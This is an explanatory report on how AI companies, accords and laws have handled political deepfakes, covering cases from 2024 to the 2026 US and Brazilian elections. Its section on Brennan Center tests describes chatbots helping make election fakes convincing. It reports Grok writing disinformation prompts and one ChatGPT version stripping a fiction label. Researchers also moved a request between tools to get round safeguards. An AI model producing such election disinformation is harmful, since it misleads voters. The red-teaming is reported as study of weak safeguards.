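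Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people under the ban. But users had organised to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. The uploaders gave them generic names that hid who they depicted. Two were of Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media suggested that someone might want those to mock him. Hugging Face did not answer the outlet's questions.

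That is roughly one model in ten, though the comparison is loose because the 5,000 are only those that 404 Media found on one site, and other copies surely exist. In the Oxford data, the top 100 models made up 0.3% of the total but about 10% of the downloads, so archivists who saved the popular ones would have preserved a much larger share of the use than of the files. Even so, Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, at least for a time.

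Hugging Face's rules on likenesses are less clear. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause prohibiting "Content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover almost any unauthorised model of a politician. 404 Media later found nothing in the policy explicitly forbidding models of real people. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page that tracks the document, dates the current version to 10 April 2025, so Hugging Face may have dropped the clause between the two accounts. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* calls consent "a core value", and the policy lets staff moderate content beyond the listed categories. They could therefore remove a model of a mayor, but an uploader can't tell beforehand whether they will.

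Hugging Face has not applied a consistent rule to models that clone political figures. It took down models that made the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, sing, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A co-founder who removed one of them said that the terms of the underlying software barred "political purposes" and that Hugging Face barred impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. China had recently blocked the site, which made the difference look political, but Hugging Face may have acted only on models that someone had pointed out.

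Outside pressure has so far concerned other harms. After the Australian regulator eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face began requiring uploaders to reduce the risk that their models would be used for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Senator Hassan's letter to the company of 30 July 2026, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), concerned non-consensual sexual images. It also noted that a feature called Spaces lets people run models on the site through a web browser. Hugging Face acts as a provider in Spaces because it has the request and the output on its own machines. It could apply a filter or a blocklist there, at least to the tools it chooses to host.

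GitHub, where developers publish the code that runs many of these models, divides its rules in a similar way. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy prohibits projects designed to make child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It doesn't mention political fakes, but GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* ban impersonation and deceptive information that harms "election integrity". A clip of a governor announcing the wrong election date would break that rule if somebody posted it on GitHub, but general voice-cloning software would not.

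### Whether open models make company controls pointless

If ElevenLabs blocks a senator's voice, a customer can download a model that clones it nearly as well, without a credit card. Some people conclude that ElevenLabs' list of blocked voices only inconveniences honest customers and sends dishonest ones elsewhere. There is some evidence that customers do move. After OpenAI suspended the developer of the Dean Phillips chatbot, the candidate's backers reportedly looked to open-source tools.

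The controls are pointless only if nearly everyone refused succeeds elsewhere. If a service refuses 100 people who want a fake of a politician and 30 of them make one with an open model, the refusals still prevented 70 fakes. No study has measured the real proportion, and it surely varies with who is refused. A foreign intelligence service would be delayed by a few hours, but someone acting on a whim might give up.

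Kramer's robocall was closer to the second kind, since the magician made the audio on a website in little more than an hour. In early 2024, making it at home would probably have taken more skill than either man had. That difficulty is an argument for company controls, but it is getting weaker. Zyphra provides a version of ZONOS3-Mini that runs in a browser, and some models need only five seconds of audio, so neither cost nor patience is much of an obstacle.

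Open models add less to the problem while lax hosted services exist, because switching to another website is easier than running an open model. A person whom ElevenLabs turned away in 2024 could instead use PlayHT or Speechify, which voiced every false statement in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test. If every hosted service adopted strong checks, open models would matter much more, because they would be the main option left.

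People who want to avoid being caught have a stronger reason to choose an open model, since using one leaves no account or payment record. But distributing the clip can still expose them. Investigators found Kramer through telephone records, and the FCC fined him for the misleading caller ID, so the case against him would have been much the same if the voice had been generated on a laptop. ElevenLabs suspended the magician's account, but with an open model there would have been no account to suspend.

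Known incidents seem to support the companies' position. ElevenLabs' software made the Biden robocall, and Synthesia's made the Wolf News, Burkina Faso and Venezuelan videos. An equally well-documented political fake made with an open-weight model is hard to find. The closest examples are the singing Xi and Biden models, but they were tools on a public site, not attempts to fool voters.

Investigators, however, are much more likely to identify a hosted tool than an open one, because hosted services keep records, can search their own output and sometimes respond to journalists. Suppose, for illustration, that open-weight models made half of all political fakes, and that investigators identified the tool in 20% of the hosted cases and 2% of the open ones. About ten in every eleven identified fakes would then come from hosted services, and there would be about a 68% chance that four identified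 cases were all hosted. The four known cases are therefore weak evidence of how common open models are.

Nobody seems to publish a count of how often the tool behind a deepfake is never identified. Ahmed reports that Resemble AI documented 821 deepfake attacks in the first half of 2026, involving about 3.46 million files, but he doesn't say which tools made them or how often anyone found out. Even the tool behind the Biden robocall might not have been identified if Pindrop had not analysed the audio, and few fakes of a county commissioner will get that much attention.

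Open models change which controls are worth using. In the earlier illustration, a blocklist of 1,000 names stopped nine attempts to clone a politician and also blocked about 950 innocent customers. If half of the nine people then used an open model, the list would prevent only four or five fakes but still block the same 950 customers. A check that inconveniences few honest people, such as asking a customer to read a new sentence aloud, keeps more of its value as open models improve.

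## The Munich accord of 2024 and what its signatories reported

No toolmaker or platform can stop fakes of politicians on its own. On 16 February 2024, less than four weeks after the Biden robocall, 20 technology companies signed a pledge about such fakes at the Munich Security Conference. Six more had signed by mid-May, according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024), and the final list has 27 names.

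The signatories of the AI Elections Accord included makers of cloning or generation tools (ElevenLabs, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Stability AI) and platforms such as TikTok, Snap and X. Of the six voice-cloning services that the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested in May 2024, only ElevenLabs signed. The non-signatories included PlayHT and Speechify, which voiced every false statement in the test. Midjourney, Synthesia and HeyGen didn't sign either.

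### What the companies promised

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers "Deceptive AI Election Content". The term means convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake how a candidate, election official or other key participant looks, sounds or acts, or that misinform voters about when, where or how to vote.

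The accord's rule concerns deception rather than consent, so it covers Kramer's robocall but probably not the advertisement with Governor Newsom and his robotic machine. NewsGuard's picture of masked men stealing ballot boxes in Venezuela is probably outside the definition too, because it showed no candidate and gave no voting instructions. The signatories also excluded models intended for research or mainly for business customers. That would seem to exempt OpenAI's Voice Engine, which was then in a limited research preview, but OpenAI reported on it anyway.

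The companies made eight commitments, and only some of them concern the making of a clone.

| Commitment | Stage it concerns |
|---|---|
| Develop technology to reduce the risk, such as watermarks, signed metadata and classifiers | Mainly making |
| Assess their models for the risk of deceptive election content | Making |
| Seek to detect such content on their own platforms | Spreading |
| Seek to deal appropriately with what they detect there | Spreading |
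| Share good practice, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals | Both |
| Tell the public how they handle such content | Both |
| Keep talking to civil society groups, academics and other experts | Neither directly |
| Support public awareness | Neither directly |

None of the accord's eight commitments requires a company to refuse a request. The second comes closest, since it has companies assess their models to improve unspecified controls. The signatories listed prevention among their goals, but a company could pursue it merely by "researching" reasonable precautions. The commitments do not mention consent checks, blocklists or prompt filters, which can stop a clone of a senator before it is made. A company could therefore let any customer clone any senator and still keep the pledge, as long as it marked the audio, studied the risk and met the other commitments.

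The commitments ran "through 2024", but the companies set no metrics, gave no deadline for any particular step and arranged no outside audit. They agreed to act in line with their own policies, and each commitment applied only where it was relevant to a company's services, according to the Munich Security Conference (2024). Just Security (2024), an online law and policy journal, objected that nobody had defined "reasonable" precautions, which left companies to decide for themselves what to allow.

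### Senator Warner's questions

On 14 May 2024 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to 26 signatories, all except the late joiner ZEFR, and gave them ten days to answer nine questions. *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), published by Warner's office, reproduces the letter. He asked how companies labelled AI-generated media, how victims of impersonation could report it and whether companies would join a common database of harmful content. He did not ask how toolmakers stopped customers from cloning candidates, or how often they refused such requests.

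Makanju (2024), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, answered those questions in a letter describing signed metadata on DALL·E 3 images, an audio watermark in Voice Engine and a ban on chatbots posing as candidates. She wrote that a classifier recognised DALL·E 3 images with "high accuracy", without giving a figure, and acknowledged that it was less reliable at distinguishing them from other generators' images. The letter doesn't mention OpenAI's most relevant safeguard at the time, DALL·E's refusal to draw candidates.

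On 7 August, Warner published the 19 replies he had received, according to MeriTalk (2024). The reply from ElevenLabs, whose software was used to make the Biden clone, is dated the next day, about 11 weeks after the deadline. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota never answered.

Senator Mark Warner thanked the companies but criticised a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced their rules, according to his office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024). He was disappointed that few offered clear ways to report impersonation.

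### How the Brennan Center rated the answers

The Brennan Center for Justice, a left-leaning policy institute at New York University, had praised the accord but called its pledges "entirely unenforceable". A year after the signing, its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed what the companies had reported, using their replies to Warner, their September 2024 updates to the accord's website, and their answers to a request the center sent the signatories in December 2024.

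For each source, the Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met by each company. It exempted companies from commitments that did not fit their business. For example, it did not expect Arm, which designs processors, to have a policy on deceptive content. It then combined each company's best rating on each commitment into a final score.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assumed good faith and accepted the companies' written claims as true. The researchers followed links the companies supplied but used no outside information to check the claims. The Center favours binding regulation, so it had some interest in finding the pledge weak, but this method gave the companies the benefit of the doubt.

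About 85% of companies gave Warner some information, but only 12 answered the Center, and fewer than half submitted an update to the accord's website. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok did all three. Responses covered an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments, or a little over five.

The Center gave 65.5% of its "not met" ratings because a company had filed no report, and the rest because the company's report did not address the commitment. Microsoft, for example, received a "not met" for assessing its models because it mentioned no such assessment in its answers, though it may well have done some.

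A "met" rating is just as easy to misread. The Brennan Center (2025) gave ElevenLabs full marks for detection partly because of its public speech classifier, the tool that had scored the robocall recording at 2%. The Center also credited ElevenLabs with assessing its models, but the evidence, taken from the company's letter to Warner, was that software and moderators monitored customers' audio, which is a different activity. The Center rated Google's September update as only a partial answer on public awareness, but gave full marks when Google later referred it back to the same update. Google's final score didn't change, because its reply to Warner had already earned full marks, but the inconsistency shows that the ratings only loosely reflect what a company did.

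### Acts and assurances

The Center published the companies' answers to its request as a file of emails, the first from Amazon's Ellen Schrantz (2025). These answers and the September updates, in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) and *Progress by company* (2024), allow a comparison of five companies that make cloning or generation tools.

| Company | Met / partly met / not met | Specific acts it reported | What it left vague or out |
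|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 / 0 / 0 | Restricted Gemini's answers about elections and extended SynthID to audio and video | Results of its tests for election misuse |
| OpenAI | 8 / 0 / 0 | Put metadata on DALL·E 3 images and counted refusals | How many requests got through |
| ElevenLabs | 6 / 1 / 1 | Blocked clones of major candidates and limited cloning to accounts with billing details | How often it blocked a clone or banned an account |
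| Microsoft | 6 / 1 / 1 | Opened a portal where candidates could report fakes | How many reports the portal received |
| Stability AI | 1 / 6 / 1 | Blocked uploaded pictures of key politicians and stylised pictures of public figures | When the blocks applied, and to which politicians |

The scores are a poor guide to how well a company protected politicians' likenesses, because half of the commitments concern sharing, transparency, outreach and education. Stability AI scored worst of the five companies, but two of its measures directly affect whether a customer could fake a politician. Stylising is a compromise, since a satirist can still have a picture of a president but nobody will mistake it for a photograph. OpenAI tried something similar in October 2026 for images of election interference.

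Stability AI's account of its own success is hard to accept as it stands. In a January 2025 email to the Center, the company said its safeguards were "successfully mitigating" harms such as election disinformation. The Princeton study found that the company's strictest blocking lasted only about a month and ended while the accord was still in force, which the email does not mention. The study did not measure stylising, though.

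The safeguards described in the email also apply to requests sent to Stability AI's own computers. The Center noted that the company had described no enforcement for models that people download. The accord explicitly covered open models.

OpenAI was the only one of the five to count refusals, estimating that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of five politicians. It also reported that about a million ChatGPT responses in the month before the election sent people to CanIVote.org, an official source of voting information. ElevenLabs answered the Center within hours, but its email added only a link to its October 2024 election update, which has almost no information about results.

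Microsoft reported many figures, mostly about education. In September 2024 it reported more than 150 training sessions for political groups, with more than 4,700 participants in 23 countries. Four months later, Matthew Masterson, its director of information integrity, told the Center that the company had trained "over three thousand participants" in total, in hundreds of sessions on deepfakes. The two counts may cover different sessions, and both counted as true under the Center's method.

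Much of what companies reported as progress also predated the accord. Just Security's list of company announcements shows that OpenAI had promised metadata for DALL·E 3, the ban on candidate chatbots and the links to CanIVote.org on 15 January 2024, a month before signing. Google had announced its limits on election answers the previous December. The companies had evidently decided on these measures without the accord. The accord is more likely to have prompted Stability AI's explicit ban on disinformation, dated 1 March 2024.

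### The case for a voluntary pledge

Companies can act faster than legislatures. The first 20 signed within a month of the robocall, while California passed its deepfake laws later and lost in court defending them. Companies can also promise restrictions that a court would strike down if a legislature imposed them. Governments could treat the pledge as a supplement to law. At the launch, Věra Jourová of the European Commission promised to support voluntary action and insist on full compliance with the law. The Brennan Center accepted that the companies' reports gave the public some accountability when many governments required none.

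A joint pledge can also help companies exchange signals that are useless to one company alone. OpenAI attaches signed metadata to its images, and during 2024 LinkedIn and TikTok began to read such metadata and label the files that carry it. Not all of this is due to the accord, but its signatories had promised this kind of cooperation.

Metadata would not have helped with the Biden robocall, which reached voters by telephone. Pindrop would have found the tool behind the call sooner if investigators could have submitted a clip to every voice company through a single system. ElevenLabs took a small step in this direction by letting Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, use ElevenLabs' models and methods to improve its detection tools. But in August 2024 Warner was still complaining that the industry had no robust, standard way of sharing information.

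Defenders of the accord can point out that the feared disaster did not happen, but this is weak evidence that the accord worked. Before the American election, Microsoft's Dave Leichtman told CyberScoop that "the proof is in the pudding" and that people would be able to look back and judge. The Center agrees that no direct evidence shows AI disinformation changing the result of a major election in 2024. However, PlayHT and Speechify had not signed the accord, so anyone who wanted a decisive fake of a candidate could have made one without a signatory's help. The lack of a disaster is probably due more to how few people tried, or how little such fakes persuade voters, than to the signatories' restraint. The Center also argues that fakes can damage trust without changing a result, which may be true but is much harder to measure.

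### What outsiders could check

The Center's main objection is that nobody outside the companies could verify what they reported. The signatories had not included civil society groups, given anyone the right to audit them or agreed on common measures.

Outsiders can gather some of the evidence themselves, because anyone with an account can test what a tool will make. Three months after ElevenLabs signed the accord, a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate found a gap in the company's protection of European Union politicians that readers could not have learned about from its reports. Company rules can restrict such tests. In May 2024, OpenAI's rules barred researchers from deliberately getting around its safeguards without its support, CyberScoop reported. By then, more than 350 people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent testing. David Vorhaus, Google's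 director for global election integrity, said his company welcomed outside scrutiny.

Outsiders can't count blocked uploads or closed accounts, so the Brennan Center proposed that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society. The Center's Larry Norden and the scholar David Evan Harris had earlier asked for monthly reports, including how much election content companies had blocked. OpenAI's single count of refusals shows that a company can produce such a number. An auditor would also need to know how many fakes got through, and would have to test for them because a company can't report fakes it didn't notice.

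### After 2024

The commitments expired at the end of 2024. The Munich Security Conference arranged a discussion between signatories and senior decision-makers in Rio de Janeiro that November. In February 2025 it held a roundtable on the accord and the future of AI in elections, with 25 people from companies, government, universities and civil society. The conference's page on the accord mentions no renewal or successor. When Warner wrote to companies again in March 2026, he presented his requests as a follow-up to those of 2024. The accord therefore seems to have lapsed without a replacement, leaving each company to set its own rules.

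By October 2025, OpenAI and Google, the two toolmakers with perfect scores, were both letting customers make pictures of politicians. The accord was no longer in force, and it would not have prohibited this anyway.

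## The 2026 elections in the United States and Brazil

The Munich accord had expired, so companies entered the 2026 election year without a joint pledge. Brazil held a general election in October, and Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November. In the United States, much depended on each company's own rules, because judges had struck down several state laws against political deepfakes. Brazil's electoral court had banned deepfakes in campaigning, regardless of what AI companies allowed.

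### What the companies promised

In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner sent technology companies a letter recommending measures to keep their tools and platforms from producing and spreading deceptive election content, whereas his 2024 letter had asked questions. Three months later, Bernard surveyed the companies' public statements and found that OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans for the midterms and Google had updated its elections page. Anthropic's plan matters little for likenesses, because its models don't generate images, video or audio. Microsoft did not appear to have updated the several commitments it made about political deepfakes before the previous election.

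Lawrence Norden, who runs the Brennan Center's work on elections, thought the companies were under less pressure than in 2024. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that as far as he could tell the accord's website had disappeared, and that a changed political climate had let many companies "off the hook". Bernard describes another pressure, from conservatives who accuse AI companies of bias. A company is more open to that accusation if it refuses to draw one party's candidate and then draws the other's. This may be a reason to write rules about scenes instead of people.

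The table sets the 2026 announcements beside each company's general rule on likenesses.

| Company | Announced for the 2026 elections | General rule on likenesses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cartoons in place of realistic images of election interference, and no political advertising | No use without consent that could confuse people about what is real |
| Google | Unspecified extra protections against misleading election images | No impersonation intended to deceive |
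| Meta | Labels on AI content and an election operations centre | Little published about what Meta AI should refuse |
| ElevenLabs | A longer list of blocked voices | Blocks the voices of listed officials and candidates |
| xAI | No clear election policy by June | No deceptive impersonation, under a policy in force since August |

xAI had no election policy, which left Grok with unusually few restrictions. Bernard cites a San Francisco Standard report that Grok would readily endorse candidates.

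OpenAI published the most detailed plan. It arranged for ChatGPT to give voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and live results from the Associated Press, in Brazil as well as the United States. It added Google's SynthID watermark to its images alongside signed C2PA metadata, and previewed a public tool that checks an image for either mark. OpenAI also endorsed a Senate bill against knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. Bernard noticed that the bills OpenAI supported don't appear to place any burden on the companies whose models make the content.

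The plan's rule on campaigning is hard to interpret. OpenAI prohibits "scaled campaign messaging", including images and video, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use its tools for "human-directed work" such as translation, planning and everyday writing. But Bernard pointed out that OpenAI's formal policy banned any use for political campaigning. OpenAI also doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled". A thousand personalised letters probably qualify, but a single fake picture of an opponent might not, even if other people share it a million times. The ban on confusing uses of a likeness would cover that picture.

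On 20 October, two weeks before the American vote, OpenAI announced that it now applied "image stylization" to requests for pictures that depict election interference or may discourage voting. Customers get a cartoon instead of a realistic image. OpenAI says this leaves room for social commentary, and that its bans on election interference and on discouraging voters still apply to cartoons. That coverage matters because a cartoon can still mislead if its text is false. A drawing of a polling station with the wrong date on its door is as harmful as a photograph if voters believe the date.

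By 28 October OpenAI had also set up an election "war room" to keep its models from going rogue and customers from breaking its terms, according to *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026). Earlier that month it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real outlets, Ahmed writes. This showed that OpenAI could find organised abuse, but the reporters were imaginary, so the case is weak evidence of how well it detects fakes of real politicians.

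### The Brennan Center's tests

Ahmed, Norden and their colleagues at the Brennan Center tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. They first gave six chatbots false claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud, using the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. All six rejected the claims, even when the researchers pressed them, but half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

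Norden told Hendrix that the second part of the study, on fakes, began with the researchers asking the chatbots how to make false election content as convincing as possible. All of them helped. The researchers then asked for 100 prompts that anyone could enter into an image generator. Most of the chatbots refused, saying the prompts would spread disinformation, but Grok wrote them and remarked that its rules allowed election disinformation. When the researchers repeated the request later, Grok supplied the prompts again without that remark.

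Every generator then produced convincing fakes. They included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Norden said each tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, which is vaguer than the counts NewsGuard and the Center for Countering Digital Hate gave in earlier tests. The study shows that all the safeguards could fail but gives little evidence of which failed most often.

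Few of the fakes Ahmed and Norden describe needed a real person's likeness, since an image of ballot theft can show an invented thief. But Norden said the tools often added convincing details that users hadn't requested, including government seals and real officials. A filter that checks requests for politicians' names would miss those officials because the user never typed their names. To catch them, a company has to inspect the finished image.

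Two of the failures happened when the researchers moved a request between tools. One version of ChatGPT refused to make a fake Homeland Security memo, offered one marked as fictional, and would not remove the mark. A faster version removed it on request. In the other case, Runway, a company best known for video generation, replaced the ballots in a tampering scene with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back. Callum Hood had warned in 2024 that voice-cloning tools with weak safeguards undermine those with stronger ones in the same way. OpenAI could fix the first problem alone because it makes both versions of ChatGPT. Runway could have prevented the second only by refusing to make the picture at all, which Ahmed thinks is sometimes the best answer.

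The Center reran its image prompts on six generators in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported that only one company had made real safety improvements. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), two had made it easier to create convincing fakes and the others had changed little. The table lists the changes the Center's researchers described.

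| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons; one version refused the fake memo outright |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its pictures | More realistic pictures with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

OpenAI's improvement probably comes from its stylisation rule, which covers scenes like the drop box, the memo and the raid. The rerun also shows how quickly a result can go out of date, since Meta AI's refusal in April suggested a safeguard that was gone by October. *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) had warned in September, after tests of six models, that people could easily bypass the companies' election safeguards.

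### Why NewsGuard's result looked so different

Days after the Brennan Center singled out OpenAI for improving, NewsGuard reported that the company's new image generator had made false, disparaging pictures of midterm candidates 80% of the time when asked. Both results can be right, because the Brennan Center asked for scenes about how elections are run, while NewsGuard asked for pictures of candidates.

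OpenAI's stylisation rule makes the same distinction. Its announcement covers pictures that depict election interference or may discourage voting, and doesn't mention candidates. A request for a man stuffing a ballot box should therefore produce a cartoon. A request for a congressional candidate in handcuffs falls outside the announced rule, because an arrest neither interferes with an election nor tells anyone not to vote. OpenAI's Images 2.5 tests divided requests in the same way.

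The scope of the rule is the most likely explanation, but OpenAI might also have extended the rule to more customers between the two tests. NewsGuard counted pictures that advanced a false claim, so it might have counted a cartoon as a failure where the Brennan Center would have counted a success. The percentage is also uncertain if NewsGuard used a small sample, as it has before. If it used 30 prompts, as in Chomnalez and Rubinson's test of Google's generator, a result of 80% would be 24 pictures, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 90%.

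None of these explanations makes the result harmless. A customer who makes a convincing picture of a candidate in a scene that never happened already breaks OpenAI's general policy on likenesses, but OpenAI's filters may not stop the picture. By contrast, OpenAI applies the stylisation rule automatically, before the customer has anything to misuse.

OpenAI could extend the same treatment to candidates. In 2025, Joanne Jang objected to blocking public figures mainly because she thought OpenAI's staff should not decide who is important enough to count. They wouldn't have to for candidates, because election authorities publish the names on the ballot. In 2026 the major parties ran about a thousand candidates for Congress and governor. In the earlier illustration, a voice blocklist of that length stopped almost one innocent customer in ten. Mistakes would do much less harm here, because a customer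 whose friend shares a candidate's name would get a cartoon of the friend.

This would protect a first-time candidate for Congress as well as a senator, and satirists could still draw cartoons of both. It would not stop a customer who uploads a photograph without typing a name, unless OpenAI also compared faces. A cartoon can spread a false accusation too, although viewers are less likely to mistake it for evidence.

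### Campaigns that faked their opponents

The best-documented fakes of candidates in 2026 came from official campaigns, which published them under their own names. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a fake video of James Talarico, a Texas state representative and the Democratic candidate for Senate. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes him standing in front of a Texas flag and appearing to say, "Radicalised white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." A voice whispers "white men", and the fake Talarico adds, "So true. So true."

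Talarico never filmed the video, but its main lines came from social media posts he had written years earlier, so the committee could defend it as an accurate quotation. The committee invented his smiling manner, however, which gives voters an impression of him that the posts don't. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny capitals in the bottom right-hand corner, and The American Prospect (2026) thought many voters might miss them.

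A company rule requiring consent would prohibit the advertisement because Talarico didn't agree to it. Under a rule against deception, someone would have to decide whether the tiny label and genuine words keep it from being deceptive. OpenAI's ban on uses that "could confuse authenticity" probably covers it, since the video looks like a real recording. HeyGen and Midjourney prohibit political campaigning, so making the advertisement with their tools would break their rules even if it had a large label.

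The label also doesn't tell viewers which company's tool made the video. In the Biden robocall case, investigators identified the tool before the public knew who had ordered the call. Here everyone knew who was responsible, so nobody needed to trace the clip to find its author. But a toolmaker can close the account used to make a video only if it knows the video came from its tool. When members of Congress objected in August to a fabricated video of a Texas Senate candidate, they wrote to Meta, whose platforms distribute such videos.

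The committee's video was one of many. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material during the election cycle, most of which did not disclose it to voters, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Raw Story is a left-leaning outlet, and its article is about Republicans. The total covers any AI-generated material, from harmless scenery to cloned opponents, so it doesn't show how many advertisements made candidates appear to say things they never said.

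Disclosure varied among advertisements in the Texas primaries. One depicted President Trump as a baby, and YouTube marked it as altered or synthetic content. John Cornyn's video of Wesley Hunt as a show dog had no disclosure, so The Texas Tribune used detection software, including Google's Gemini, which put the probability of AI at 99%. The Hunt video was obviously not real footage, and the software would have been more useful for the Talarico video, where the picture was plausible and the label was easy to miss.

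Texas has had a criminal law against deepfake videos since 2019, but it applies only to videos published within 30 days of an election and intended to injure a candidate or influence the result. A campaign can release a deepfake attack months earlier without violating the law. The Senate bill OpenAI prefers would apply more broadly, but it had not become law when the company described its plan.

### Brazil's ban

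Brazil regulates election campaigns directly. Its Superior Electoral Court, which writes binding rules for elections and judges disputes about them, adopted Resolution 23.732 in February 2024, before that year's municipal elections. The October 2026 vote was the first general election since then.

The resolution prohibits campaign material that uses synthetic audio or video to create, replace or alter a person's image or voice in order to harm or favour a candidate. The ban covers living, dead and fictitious people, and applies even with the person's permission. Candidates who break it can lose their registration or, after the election, their office. Other AI-generated campaign material must carry a clear label. Campaigns also may not use a chatbot to simulate a conversation with a candidate, a rule that would have prohibited Dean.Bot.

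Consent is therefore no defence in Brazil, although it is the main test at Synthesia and was the main test for living people on Sora. The Talarico advertisement would have been illegal in Brazil, and Andrew Cuomo's video of himself washing windows high above New York most likely would have been too. The drawback is that a candidate who is losing the ability to speak might not be allowed to campaign with a voice clone, and a party can't put an opponent in an animated satire as freely as Governor Newsom's critics did.

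The ban spares Brazil's electoral court some of the hardest judgments that toolmakers face, such as whether a label was large enough or whether the person shown really agreed. It also covers flattering fakes, which Judge Mendez criticised California for leaving out of its law. Such a ban would still be unconstitutional in the United States, because it restricts far more speech than the statute he struck down.

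The penalty suits the kind of fake that American campaigns made in 2026, because a party committee that publishes a clone of an opponent under its own name is easy to identify and its candidate has a lot to lose. The penalty is much weaker against someone like the magician Steve Kramer hired, who was not running for office, or an anonymous supporter using an open-weight model. In those cases the court relies more on platforms, which can be liable if they fail to remove prohibited material promptly during the election period.

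The resolution regulates campaigns and platforms but doesn't specify whose voices a voice-cloning company must refuse to clone, so toolmakers' own rules still mattered in Brazil. OpenAI announced its cartoon rule on 20 October, 16 days after the first round of voting and five days before the run-off, in an update that it framed around the American midterms.

### California's rule for generators

The California AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, three months before the midterms. Unlike Brazil's resolution, it applies to the companies that make the tools. It covers image, video and audio generators that are publicly available in California and have more than a million monthly users or visitors.

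Those companies have three main duties. They must put a hidden disclosure in what their systems make, giving the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible. They must let customers add a visible label. They must also offer the public a free tool that checks whether a file came from their system. The penalty under the act is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

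The act doesn't stop anyone from making a fake of a senator. Companies must offer a visible label, but customers decide whether to add it, and those who want to deceive won't. Google could therefore remove the visible watermark from Gemini's pictures in the same months that the act took effect, as long as it offered the option and kept the hidden mark.

The hidden disclosure could still be valuable for campaign advertisements, because it identifies the company that made the tool. If the Talarico video had carried one, a journalist with the original file could have learned which company to ask. But a campaign edits its clips together before publishing, and metadata may not survive the editing. A watermark such as SynthID is more likely to. OpenAI acknowledges in its guidance on its checking tool, which Bernard cites, that a determined person can strip the marks.

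Someone also has to look for the labels. Norden objected that the act lets each company use a mark that other companies' tools can't read, so a voter who finds a suspicious picture may have to try several checkers. Many people will ask a chatbot instead. In the Center's first tests, chatbots were poor at identifying AI-generated pictures and sometimes described ones they had made themselves as real photographs. The researchers tested the chatbots again after the act took effect, and Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most weren't looking for the labels at all.

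Norden told Hendrix that Gemini was the exception. It read the metadata, identified more of the fakes and presented the metadata as only one piece of information. That caution is important because a missing mark doesn't prove that a photograph is real. The picture may come from an open-weight model or from a service too small for the act to cover, or someone may have removed the mark.

California has already extended the scheme, but the new duties only begin in January 2027, after the 2026 elections. Large platforms will then have to detect such marks and show users what they contain. Sites that host generative models will be barred from knowingly offering models that omit the disclosures, which could affect Hugging Face and Civitai.

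### Counting false claims

NewsGuard also tracked the spread of false claims about the midterms. By 26 October it had counted 432 appearances of 32 claims on 12 platforms, EconoTimes reported. X accounted for 57% of the confirmed appearances, and 17 of the claims originated there. Fourteen claims alleged election fraud, the subject that OpenAI's cartoon rule addresses most directly.

The tracker doesn't show how many of the claims used AI, and people can make false claims about fraud without an image. It also counts appearances rather than viewers, though one post by a famous account may matter more than a hundred by unknown ones. Neither the tracker nor the tests of image generators measured whether anybody changed their vote.

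The platforms have data that would answer some of these questions, such as how many people saw a fake before it came down. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reviewed Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok before the vote. According to EconoTimes, the institute found that the platforms had moved some election work from professional fact-checkers and safety staff to automated systems and users, disclosed little about how they tested their AI features, and gave outside researchers little or no access to those systems.
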